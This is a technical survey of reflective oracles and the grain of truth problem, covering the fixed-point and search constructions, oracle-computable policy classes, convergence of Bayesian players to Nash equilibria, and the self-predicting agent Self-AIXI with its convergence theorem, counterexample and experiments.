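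Let o be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − o. If o were below 1/2, T would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and o would be 1, a contradiction. If o were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and o would be 0, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question yes with probability 1/2. This is allowed because T then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may randomize its answer.

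If the program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives o = 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

If a program could determine with certainty that its probability of outputting 1 was exactly 1/2, it could then output 1 every time, which would still be a contradiction. A single oracle answer is never enough to determine this, because the oracle can answer either yes or no when the probability is exactly 1/2. Agents that use such calls to choose between actions randomise for the same reason, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they play a Nash equilibrium.

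### Completing the probabilities

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.8. For p from 0.3 to 0.8, neither condition applies.

Wyeth and colleagues require the oracle to have a single cutoff q in this range. It answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q, and may randomise only when p equals q. Its answers are then the same as for a program that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.6, the missing 0.5 is split into 0.3 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0. This step, called completion, turns the program's semimeasure into a measure. Completion never lowers the probability of an output, so a mixture that dominated a class beforehand still does so afterwards.

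A program can find q by binary search. With q = 0.6, the answers for 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16 are yes, no, no and yes, so q lies between 0.5625 and 0.625. Each call halves the interval, so ten calls narrow it to less than 0.001. If q is one of the numbers tested, such as 1/2, the answer there may be random, but the search converges to 1/2 either way because every later answer keeps the half of the interval nearer 1/2. The search never runs T, so it works even if T runs forever.

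*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a looser definition that lets the oracle randomise anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The binary search then converges to a random number, and the completed probability is the expected value of that number. For example, if a program never outputs anything and the oracle answers every question about it by flipping a fair coin, the search is equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 1, so the completed probability is 1/2.

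Completion depends on the program as well as on its output probabilities. Two programs that run forever can have different completions, even if one merely simulates the other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes completion as consistent when one program runs another, but the definition guarantees this only if the outer program uses the oracle to find the inner program's completed probabilities.

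Completed probabilities are computable to any precision with the oracle, whereas the forecasts of Solomonoff's M are only limit computable. Kusum shows that this helps when every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the other bits follow no computable rule. M can fail to learn the repetition, but a dominating mixture of completed measures always learns it. The proof constructs a predictor that follows the rule at every second bit and copies the mixture's forecasts elsewhere. This predictor is computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the mixture's class and the mixture dominates it. Because the two differ only at the repeated bits, dominance makes the mixture's total log loss on those bits finite, so the probability it gives them must converge to 1.

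### Existence by a fixed-point theorem

An oracle's answers to some questions affect the correct answers to others, so it isn't obvious that an oracle can satisfy all these conditions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues use a large table to prove that such an oracle exists. The table contains the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and, for each state a program can be in, a number meant to be the probability that the program will output 1.

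The next step is to update every entry using the current table. If a program is about to output 1 or 0, its new entry is that output. Otherwise, its new entry is the average of the entries for the states that can come next. If the program is calling the oracle, the weights come from the table. The new entry for a question is 1 if the program's entry is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any entry between 0 and 1 is allowed. A table that can stay unchanged under this update gives a reflective oracle.

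The self-defeating program shows why the freedom at equality matters. The updated answer is 1 when o is below 1/2 and 0 when o is above 1/2. The freedom at equality allows 1/2 to be updated to 1/2. If the answer there had to be 0 or 1, the update would leave no value of o unchanged.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that Nash equilibria exist, extends this argument to infinitely many entries. It requires that the permitted updates of each table form a non-empty, closed and convex set, and that if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their permitted updates both converge, the limiting update is permitted for the limiting table. The rule for questions meets the last condition only because it permits every value at equality.

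Each program's entry can serve as the cutoff q, as intended. By induction on t, the entry is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. These bounds hold for every t, so they also hold in the limit as t grows. If a program runs forever, the averaging rule doesn't determine its entry, so the oracle can complete it in different ways.

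For a finite set of questions, a Nash equilibrium can replace the fixed-point theorem if the programs ask only those questions and make a bounded number of calls. Each question has a player who chooses yes or no. The expected reward for yes is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the reward for no is p. The player's best response is therefore the answer a reflective oracle must give. Since a program may ask the same question several times and needs independent answers, the game also has players who copy the main ones, and variants of Matching Pennies force the copies to randomise in the same proportions as the main players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers.

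### A search through partial oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an algorithm that, in the limit, approximates a reflective oracle for all questions. The fixed-point theorem gives no way to do this.

The algorithm lists all possible questions and builds partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k answers only the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It extends a partial oracle at level k − 1 if each of their first k − 1 answers differs by at most 2⁻ᵏ. These extensions form a tree with finitely many partial oracles at each level.

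To test a partial oracle at level k, the algorithm runs each program in the first k questions for at most k steps. Whenever the program calls the oracle, the algorithm subtracts the largest possible rounding error, 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, from the probability of yes and from the probability of no, and stops the program with the remaining probability. It also stops any program that asks a question outside the first k. The test therefore never overestimates how likely a program is to output 0 or 1. If these lower bounds already violate one of the two conditions for a reflective oracle, the algorithm rejects the partial oracle.

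Suppose the self-defeating program's question is among the first ten, and the program finishes within ten steps. At level 10, the answers are multiples of 1/1024. If the partial oracle answers yes with probability 511/1024, the program gets a no, and so outputs 1, with probability at least

1 − 511/1024 − 1/2048 = 1025/2048

This is above 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes, and the algorithm rejects it. Similar calculations show that the only answer that passes is 512/1024, or 1/2.

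If every extension of a partial oracle fails, the algorithm goes back and tries another branch. For example, at level 3 the program may not have had time to finish, and the algorithm may have chosen 0 as the probability of yes. Later extensions can change that answer by at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8, so it can never reach 1/2, and the algorithm eventually abandons the branch.

The search can't run out of branches, because a reflective oracle exists by the fixed-point theorem, and rounding its answers at every level gives an infinite path that passes every test. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to it finitely often and the choice there eventually stops changing. Along the final path, the underestimates rise to the true probabilities, so the answers converge to a reflective oracle. This oracle is therefore limit computable, but we can't tell at any stage whether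 a dead end deeper in the tree will change the current answers.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls this proof constructive. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it works depends on the fixed-point theorem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a version of AIXI with such an oracle has a randomising anytime algorithm.

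### Joint and conditional probabilities

Questions to a reflective oracle are about programs that take the history as input and output only the next symbol, whereas the programs in Solomonoff's prior print whole sequences. Without an oracle, the conditional probabilities of a next-symbol program are lower semicomputable, because we can run it on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each output.

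The converse also holds. Given rising lower bounds on the conditional probabilities of the symbols 0 and 1, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and assign more of that interval to each symbol as the bounds rise. It outputs the symbol whose part contains the number. If the final probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, half of the interval is never assigned, and the program runs forever with probability 1/2.

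The search relies on lower bounds for conditional probabilities, because lower bounds for the joint probabilities of whole strings would not be enough. Suppose a string x has probability 0.8 and x followed by a 1 has probability 0.2, so the conditional probability of the 1 is 0.25. At some stage, the lower bounds for both strings might be 0.2, giving a ratio of 1. In a test with p = 1/2, the algorithm would then require the answer yes, although the correct answer is no, and would reject a correct partial oracle.

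If a semimeasure's conditional probabilities are lower semicomputable, its joint probabilities are too, because multiplying rising lower bounds on the conditionals gives a rising lower bound on the joint probability. The converse is false because M's joint probabilities are lower semicomputable but its conditional probabilities aren't. M therefore doesn't belong to the narrower class of semimeasures with lower semicomputable conditionals.

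Narrowing the class excludes only semimeasures that lose probability, since every lower semicomputable measure is estimable. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the completed class contains every estimable measure, for every reflective oracle. The 2016 paper calls the output probabilities of programs with an oracle "lower semicomputable", but Wyeth and colleagues avoid the term. Such a program can sample the oracle's random answers, but it isn't clear that a program can compute rising lower bounds on the resulting probabilities.

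### Why the oracle doesn't decide halting

A reflective oracle can be used to find what a program outputs if it outputs something, but not whether it will, so it does not solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine T runs program n and outputs 1 if n halts, and the oracle is asked whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If n halts, the oracle must answer yes. If n runs forever, so does T, and the oracle may still answer yes.

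*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. Let O be a limit computable reflective oracle, and suppose that some program using O answers halting questions correctly with probability above 1/2. One more call to O makes the answer always right. A program that can decide halting can also compute any limit computable quantity to a given precision, because it can check whether the successive approximations will ever again change by more than a given amount.

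So we can write a program P that computes, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers yes when asked whether P outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. P outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Unlike the earlier self-defeating program, P is deterministic, so O must always give the same answer about it. If O answers yes, the estimate is at least 2/3 and P outputs 0, so O should have answered no. If O answers no, the estimate is at most 1/3 and P outputs 1, so O should have answered yes.

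A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable. A program could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite.

The post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* studies a related oracle that must give a program's output when the program returns true or false, and may guess when the program runs forever. The post proves that no single program can decide halting with every such oracle. A commenter notes that some consistent guessing oracles and some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs that use them is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle can't decide ordinary halting, because a halting oracle can't decide halting for programs that use it.

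### Larger alphabets and uncomputable oracles

The 2016 construction allows only two output symbols, so it has to encode percepts as bit strings. Fallenstein had already proposed a version for more than one bit in *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015). Wyeth and colleagues extended the existence and limit-computability proofs to any finite alphabet.

With three symbols, the oracle needs a cutoff for each one. If a program runs forever, any one cutoff could be 1/2, but three such cutoffs would sum to 1.5, so the new definition requires the cutoffs to sum to 1. In the fixed-point proof, each program state has a probability distribution over the symbols instead of a single number, and an average of such distributions is itself a distribution. The search also checks that each symbol has at most one threshold with a random answer and that the cutoffs can still sum to 1. The definition can also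 separate actions from percepts, so that the oracle completes a policy only with actions and an environment only with percepts.

Wyeth and colleagues also found that not all reflective oracles are limit computable. If a program runs forever on every input without calling the oracle, we can choose its completed probabilities freely, and by the fixed-point theorem, the oracle's other answers can be made consistent with this choice. Any probability measure, however uncomputable, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

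The same freedom means that some reflective oracles do decide halting. We can set the completed probability of a 1 on input n to 1 if program n halts and to 0 if it doesn't. The halting proof implies that such an oracle is not limit computable. No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are only countably many programs. Wyeth and colleagues leave open which measures, other than the estimable ones, are computable with every reflective oracle.

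## A policy class that contains its own Bayes-optimal policies, 2016 to 2025

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* used reflective oracles to construct the first large class of policies with the grain of truth property. The class consists of all the policies that programs can carry out by querying one fixed reflective oracle. If a player's beliefs about the other players come from a suitable prior over this class, the class contains a best response to those beliefs. The paper left some definitions and proofs incomplete, and Wyeth and colleagues completed them in 2025.

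### Policies computable with the oracle

The class consists of the policies defined by programs that read a history and output an action, and that may toss coins and call the oracle. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle's completion divides the missing probability among the actions, so every program yields a policy. We can therefore list the whole class by listing the programs, without checking which ones halt. Because the class is countable, a prior can give every member a positive weight.

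Every estimable policy belongs to the class, whichever reflective oracle we fix. Suppose a policy takes action α with probability 1/√2, about 0.707. A program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, computing 1/√2 to the same precision, until it is clear which number is larger. It outputs α if the random number is smaller. This program never calls the oracle and halts with probability 1, so its output probabilities already sum to 1 and need no completion.

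The class also contains policies that aren't estimable, because one member dominates all the others, including every estimable policy, and by Putnam's argument no estimable policy can do that. If the oracle is limit computable, so is every policy in the class.

### Choosing the better action

A best response belongs to the class if the environment is estimable with the oracle. A program can then compute the value of each action to any precision by ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon.

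The remaining difficulty is exact ties, which no finite precision can confirm. A reflective oracle removes this difficulty. Let T be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and 0 otherwise, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the two actions. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability. The policy asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no.

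If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, T outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the policy takes α. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.4 and the policy takes β. If both actions are worth 0.6, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal. The policy is therefore exactly optimal in every case, and the program never has to detect a tie.

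With more than two actions, the program compares each new action with the best one so far, so choosing among four actions takes three calls. The method also works only if a program can estimate the discount weights and their sums, as it can for geometric discounting with a rational γ.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated this result without proof in 2015. The policy may randomise when there is a tie. Each environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that the class typically doesn't contain it.

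### Players who know each other's programs

The same test produces a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the others' programs. Suppose two players of Matching Pennies care only about the next reward. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, shows heads with probability p, and player 2 shows heads with probability q. For player 1, heads is worth q and tails is worth 1 − q, so the formula gives q, and her program tests whether q is above 1/2. For player 2, heads is worth 1 − p and tails is worth p, so his program tests whether 1 − p is above 1/2.

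If q were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, and q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were below 1/2, player 1 would always show tails and q would be 1, also a contradiction. So q is 1/2, and since player 2 randomises only in a tie, p is 1/2 too, although neither program contains an instruction to toss a fair coin.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in every computable game with finitely many players. Each program uses its own source code to work out what the others are responding to, then constructs a best response to them. The programs get the probabilities they need from the oracle, so they don't simulate one another. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the players respond optimally even after histories that never occur.

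### A mixture inside the class

Players who don't know each other's programs need beliefs about them. A player's best response is in the class only if those beliefs are also estimable with the oracle.

This is straightforward if the prior weights are estimable and sum to 1. A program can pick a policy at random according to the weights and let it choose actions for the percepts in the history. If its choices match the actions in the history, the program outputs the policy's next action. Otherwise, the program starts again. A comment on the post *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this method, called rejection sampling, fails for the weights that Solomonoff induction usually uses.

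Those weights, 2^(−K(π)), are lower semicomputable and sum to less than 1. No program can compute the shortfall, so an attempt to draw a policy may never finish. The mixture's forecasts can't be computed directly either because, like M's, they are ratios of two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. The oracle could complete the forecasts if some program sampled from them, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether any program does.

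Their solution is a program Q that refers to itself. Write π(h) for the probability that policy π takes the actions in history h, given the percepts in h, and ζ for the policy the oracle creates by completing Q. After history h, Q outputs action a with probability

Σ w(π) · π(ha) / ζ(h)

The denominator is now Q's completed probability for the actions so far. Q can compute it to any precision by querying the oracle about Q's behaviour at earlier steps, without running itself. The numerator still has only rising lower bounds, but dividing these by the denominator gives rising lower bounds on the ratio, which is enough for Q to sample from it.

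Completion never lowers a probability, so ζ gives action a at least the probability that Q does. It follows that

ζ(ha) = ζ(h) · ζ(a | h) ≥ ζ(h) · Σ w(π) · π(ha) / ζ(h) = Σ w(π) · π(ha)

So ζ belongs to the class and dominates every member of it. The same inequality for h shows that Q's output probabilities never sum to more than 1.

For example, suppose there are only two policies, "always α" with weight 0.3 and "always β" with weight 0.2. At the first step, Q outputs α with probability 0.3 and β with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. Suppose the oracle completes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If the first action is α, only "always α" is still possible, and Q outputs α again with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The oracle might complete this to 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule would give 1. ζ still learns, because the probability it assigns to an unbroken run of α can never fall below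 0.3, so the conditional probability of another α must converge to 1.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* had already used division by the mixture's completed probabilities. It argued that this isn't circular because each division uses only a shorter history, but didn't write out the self-referring program.

Kusum shows that, for binary sequences, a dominant member can also contain all the information in the class. Kusum takes a dominant predictor and changes its forecasts only after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After each of these strings, the new forecast stores one forecast p of one member of the class by giving a 1 the probability 1/3 + p/3. For example, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.533, and tripling 0.533 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability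 that the old one did. A program with access to the new predictor's forecasts can compute every member of the class without the oracle. Kusum leaves open whether this is true of every dominant member.

### Which priors the theorems cover

According to its abstract, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* provides Bayes-optimal policies for every lower semicomputable prior. Wyeth and colleagues prove different results depending on whether the weights sum to 1.

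| Positive prior weights over the class | What the class contains |
|---|---|
| Lower semicomputable, summing to 1 | The exact mixture and a Bayes-optimal policy for it |
| Lower semicomputable, summing to less than 1 | A policy ζ that dominates the mixture, and a best response to the belief that others follow ζ |
| Not lower semicomputable | No general guarantee |

Weights of the first kind are automatically estimable, for the same reason as lower semicomputable measures. Solomonoff-style weights are of the second kind. A player with such weights is Bayes-optimal for the completed beliefs ζ, which can differ from the exact posterior, as in the example with α and β.

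Wyeth and colleagues define a weak and a strong form of the grain of truth property. Both require the class to contain a Bayes-optimal policy for each player. The weak form also requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual game, whichever policies from the class the others follow. This is the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The strong form requires each player's beliefs to be a mixture of environments that gives positive weight to the true one, meaning the game together with the other players. The weak form is enough to prove convergence if the players know the game. Otherwise, the proof uses the strong form and replaces the Bayes-optimal policy with Thompson sampling.

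### Convergence in known repeated games

Suppose a game with computable rewards repeats forever. Each player knows their own rewards, sees everyone's actions, believes that the others independently follow ζ, and plays a best response from the class. These best responses are in the class, so ζ dominates them and the weak property holds. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching to another policy.

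In Matching Pennies, the players must therefore come close to tossing fair coins. Wyeth and colleagues note this for γ near 0, but it also holds for patient players. Suppose γ = 0.9 and player 1 is about to show heads with probability 0.6. Player 2 could show tails now and toss a coin from then on, for a value of 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.51, so in a 0.001-equilibrium player 2 must expect at least 0.509. The two values sum to 1, so player 1 expects at most 0.491. But she could get 0.5 by tossing a coin, an improvement of at least 0.009, so the players can't be in a 0.001-equilibrium.

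Bayesian players end up randomising here, which is surprising because a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response. The oracle supplies the randomness when a player's two actions have exactly the same value.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* claimed that its class "immediately implies" convergence in repeated games. But it defined a class of environments, while Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a class of policies, and it didn't check the theorem's conditions. It also stated that all players must know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues found this unnecessary, since players only need beliefs that dominate what the others do. *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth's announcement of the 2025 paper, describes it as essentially a journal version of the earlier paper, with implicit definitions and algorithms made explicit.

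### Convergence in unknown games

Bayes-optimal players who don't know the game may never approach an equilibrium, even with a strong grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* demonstrates this with two players of Matching Pennies who don't know the rules or even that they have an opponent. Player 1 repeats the sequence α, α, β forever, and player 2 always plays α. Player 1 wins two thirds of the time and player 2 one third. Either could win every time by responding to the other's pattern.

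With suitable dogmatic priors, both policies are Bayes-optimal, because each player believes that deviating is too likely to lead to hell to be worth the risk. This can't happen in a known game, because the players know what reward each combination of actions brings.

The theorem for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling, which explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in mean. Each player has a prior over environments, and the oracle completes percept probabilities as well as action probabilities. The class of environments contains every computable game combined with any policies from the policy class, so it includes each player's true environment. A player need not know at the start that other players exist.

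The last step of the proof uses the fact that each player's expected shortfall goes to zero. When the expected shortfall is 0.0001, for example, the probability of a shortfall of 0.01 or more is at most 1 per cent. So for any ε > 0, the probability that a player is within ε of a best response tends to 1 for every player, and the players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leike gave the original proof in his thesis. With a limit computable oracle, the policies are limit computable too, and the same policies work in every computable game.

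For this to work, the policy class has to contain Thompson sampling. One complication is that a Thompson sampler's actions depend on which environment it last drew, but a policy may depend only on the history. Wyeth and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each draw is, given the actions taken since then. Suppose two environments were equally likely to be drawn, and the optimal policy is to take α in the first and to toss a coin between α and another action in the second. After a single α, the sampler is following the first policy with probability 2/3.

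The prior must also be estimable and sum to 1. If the weights sum to only 0.5, half of the attempts to draw an environment never finish. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to 1. The construction of Q doesn't solve this either, because it produces a dominating mixture and Thompson sampling needs the individual weights. The convergence theorem for unknown games therefore doesn't cover the usual weights 2^(−K).

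The equilibrium in an unknown game is also weaker than the one between players who know each other's programs. The players learn only about the history that occurs, so they may respond poorly to other histories. They can also reach an equilibrium and still do badly, as when both defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the impossibility theorems don't apply

The oracle-computable class meets most of Nachbar's diversity conditions. It contains every computable variation of its members, such as the same policy with two actions swapped. But for some of its randomising policies, it contains no deterministic policy that picks only actions the randomising policy might take.

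Wyeth and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that works through a list of programs. At step t, it queries the oracle about whether the tth program would output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class is on the list, say at position 50. At step 50, that deterministic policy takes an action that the constructed policy never takes, so it can't be the deterministic version that Nachbar requires. The constructed policy is also on the list, and when it reaches its own position, it queries the oracle about itself and so has to toss a fair coin.

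The evil twin from Nachbar's argument doesn't work against a player who randomises, because a program in this class can compute the player's probabilities but not the outcome of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

Foster and Young's theorem and the convergence theorem can both be true because they make different assumptions about the rewards. Foster and Young change the rewards by random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution, which rules out exact ties between actions. The convergence theorem covers only computable rewards, and because there are countably many of these, such a draw produces one with probability zero. Ties are possible in the games that the convergence theorem covers because the oracle influences the players' forecasts. The mixture includes many programs that never halt, and Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle can complete them so that the two actions have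 exactly equal value.

The assumption that rewards are computable matters for this question, although Wyeth and colleagues say it loses no significant generality. Players who use the same ζ in a game with randomly perturbed rewards satisfy Foster and Young's conditions, so for almost all rewards at least one player never learns to predict the other. We could make the rewards computable by choosing the oracle after them, but then the players' forecasts would depend on each other's rewards, which Foster and Young rule out.

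### The assumption of a shared oracle

All of these results assume that every player uses the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify as a description of real players.

In a coordination game, two players each show heads or tails, and both get a reward of 1 if the coins match. If they know each other's programs and care only about the next reward, each program queries the oracle on whether the other shows heads with probability above 1/2. The oracle's answers are consistent if both players always show heads, both always show tails, or both toss fair coins, and a reflective oracle exists for each case. Players who share an oracle automatically settle on the same equilibrium. If one used an oracle that leads to heads and the other an oracle that leads to tails, their coins would never match.

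Learning players depend less on the oracle, because they can correct their forecasts as they observe each other. But they still need to share it to ensure that each player's policy is in the other's class. If player 1's oracle is limit computable, her class contains only limit computable policies. Player 2 could have a different reflective oracle that lets him compute a policy that isn't limit computable. Player 1's prior gives that policy no weight, so the theorems don't apply if he follows it.

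The players could agree on a standard oracle, such as the one found by the search through partial oracles. But the result of that search depends on the order in which it lists the questions, which is as arbitrary as the choice of universal machine in Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that predicts its own behaviour, since only that agent has to use the oracle. The environment only has to belong to the class.

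*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts the 2016 class as a solution, but only for agents that don't consider themselves part of their environment. *Attacking the grain of truth problem* questions whether reflective oracles are useful outside games. It argues that if few realistic environments require such an oracle, except those with several agents, then either the oracle is a poor model or agents need a special design for dealing with one another. The post calls it unlikely that an agent could surpass humans at nearly everything else, including physics and mathematics, and still fail badly at games.

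Kusum's results suggest that the oracle has some use in ordinary prediction. Kusum proves that the dominant predictor is calibrated on every binary sequence. For example, if it gives a 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 at enough steps, the frequency of 1s at those steps gets arbitrarily close to that range, provided that forecasts near the ends of the range are given less weight. The proof resembles Kusum's argument about repeated bits, but here the second predictor corrects any persistent bias in the first one's forecasts. The argument doesn't carry over directly to Solomonoff's M, because a predictor built from M's forecasts may lie outside M's class.

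## Agents that predict their own actions, 2023 to 2025

The oracle-computable class contains a mixture over policies, ζ, which players can use to predict one another. An agent can also use such a mixture to predict itself. AIXI does not need to, because it finds its next action by searching through all its possible future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, which replaces almost all of this search with a prediction of what it will do.

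### One step of planning

Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. It updates the environment mixture ξ only on percepts and the policy mixture ζ only on its own actions. At each step it takes the action

aₜ = argmax over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γV(hae)], summed over e

where V(hae) is the value, in ξ, of following ζ from then on. AIXI's formula has a maximum over actions at every future step. Self-AIXI's has only one, at the present step, and after that the agent averages over the actions it expects to take. It still counts rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

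Suppose the agent knows that action A always gives a reward of 0.6 and action B always gives 0.2. Its policy mixture gives weight 0.01 to "always A" and 0.99 to tossing a fair coin at each step. The agent expects a value of 0.402 from its own future behaviour, but it takes A because A is better now whatever it does later. After seeing itself take A ten times, it gives "always A" a weight of 0.91 and expects a value of 0.582.

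In harder problems, the improvements build on one another. At first, the agent takes the best action assuming that it will then follow ζ's rough predictions. Once ζ predicts these improved choices, the agent takes the best action assuming that it will keep making them, which is similar to planning two steps ahead. Catt and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero and MuZero, game-playing programs that search for good moves and train a network to predict the search results.

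### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, measured under the agent's own beliefs ξ. Their proof, which needed a repair in 2026, has two main steps. Let Δ(h) be the gap, after history h, between the best value in ξ and the value of following ζ.

The first step assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. ζ then dominates that policy, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies with the roles of policies and environments exchanged, and the agent's forecasts of its own actions converge to the true probabilities. When ζ predicts the action the agent is about to choose, the agent gains almost nothing by choosing it rather than following ζ. The remaining expected gain is denoted β.

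The second step uses β to bound the whole gap. By the Bellman equations,

Δ(h) ≤ gain from one action + γ · largest expected gap after any one action

Suppose the largest expected gap were no bigger than the gap after the action the agent takes. The average gap δ would then satisfy δ ≤ β + γδ, so it would be at most β/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.001, this bound is 0.01.

But the largest gap may follow an action that the agent never takes. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This means that, from some step on, the largest gap is on average at most 1 + α times the gap after the agent's own action, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. The bound then becomes β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), or about 0.018 for α = 0.05. The assumption is stricter for more patient agents, since 1 + α must be below 2 at γ = 0.5 but below about 1.01 at γ = 0.99.

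Under these two assumptions, the expected gap between the best possible value in ξ and Self-AIXI's value in ξ goes to zero in every environment in the class. If Legg-Hutter intelligence is calculated with posterior weights instead of prior weights, Self-AIXI's score approaches the maximum.

Matching AIXI's performance in the true environment requires the further assumption that the agent learns to predict what would happen if it switched to AIXI's policy. On-policy convergence covers only the policy the agent follows. Catt and colleagues also prove a version of the self-optimising theorem. It requires that, after every history, following ζ is worth nearly as much in ξ as following the policies that learn to act optimally. They leave open whether any interesting classes meet this requirement.

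### Accurate self-prediction and a missed reward

An example shows why the off-policy assumption is needed. Action A always gives a reward of 0.6. Action B gives 0 the first time and 1 on each consecutive repeat. The agent knows these rewards and has γ = 0.9, so the best plan is to take B forever, with a value of 0.9. Its policy class gives equal weight to two policies. The "steady" policy starts with A and then always repeats its last action. The "clumsy" policy takes B with probability 0.1 at every step.

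The steady policy never switches from A to B, so if the agent took B, it would conclude that it was following the clumsy policy and expect to return to A most of the time. Its future would then have a value of 0.559, so taking B has a value of 0.9 · 0.559, or about 0.503. Taking A has a value of at least 0.554, so the agent takes A.

A similar calculation shows that the agent would repeat B after taking it. It therefore follows the steady policy, which is in the class, as the theorem requires. After 50 steps, the clumsy policy's weight has fallen to about 0.5 per cent, and the agent predicts its own actions almost perfectly. But its value stays at 0.6 forever, when it could have been 0.9. The gap is close to 0.3 after A and 0.441 after B. The ratio of the two gaps is about 1.47, well above the limit of 1.11, so the off-policy assumption fails.

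Catt and colleagues conjectured that their assumption holds except for some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, disproves this with an adaptation of the dogmatic prior. For some universal machine and some computable environment, Self-AIXI with a Solomonoff prior never converges to the best response to its own beliefs. According to the paper, Cole Wyeth pointed out the same failure at about the same time, without a rigorous proof.

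Planning further ahead helps in some cases. In the example, taking B four times is worth 0.611 even if the agent then follows the clumsy policy, so an agent that planned four steps ahead would find the higher reward. But Meulemans and colleagues prove their result for every fixed planning depth. The result shows only that bad machines exist, as do the theorems on dogmatic priors.

### Experiments with a self-model

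Catt and colleagues tested the idea with the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, which predicts percepts with context trees and plans by sampling possible futures. The original version chooses actions in the later part of each simulated future uniformly at random. The self-predicting version instead takes these actions from a second context-tree model, trained on the agent's past actions.

Each agent ran once in each environment for 10,000 steps and simulated 500 futures for each decision. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps. The rewards in these tests don't lie between 0 and 1.

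| Environment | AIXI approximation | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the first two environments, which were easier, but self-prediction gave a clear advantage in the last three. The original agent can also reach optimal performance in those three with more data and computation. It is unclear from single runs how much of the difference is luck. Both agents searched many steps ahead, so the experiment tested whether a self-model improves search, but not whether an agent with a self-model can do without it.

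### A policy class that contains the self-predictor

Catt and colleagues left open which policy classes contain Self-AIXI's policy. This question is the grain of truth problem for a single agent. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to a class changes the mixture ζ, which may in turn change the policy. Adding ζ to the class doesn't cause this problem, because averaging a mixture with itself leaves it unchanged.

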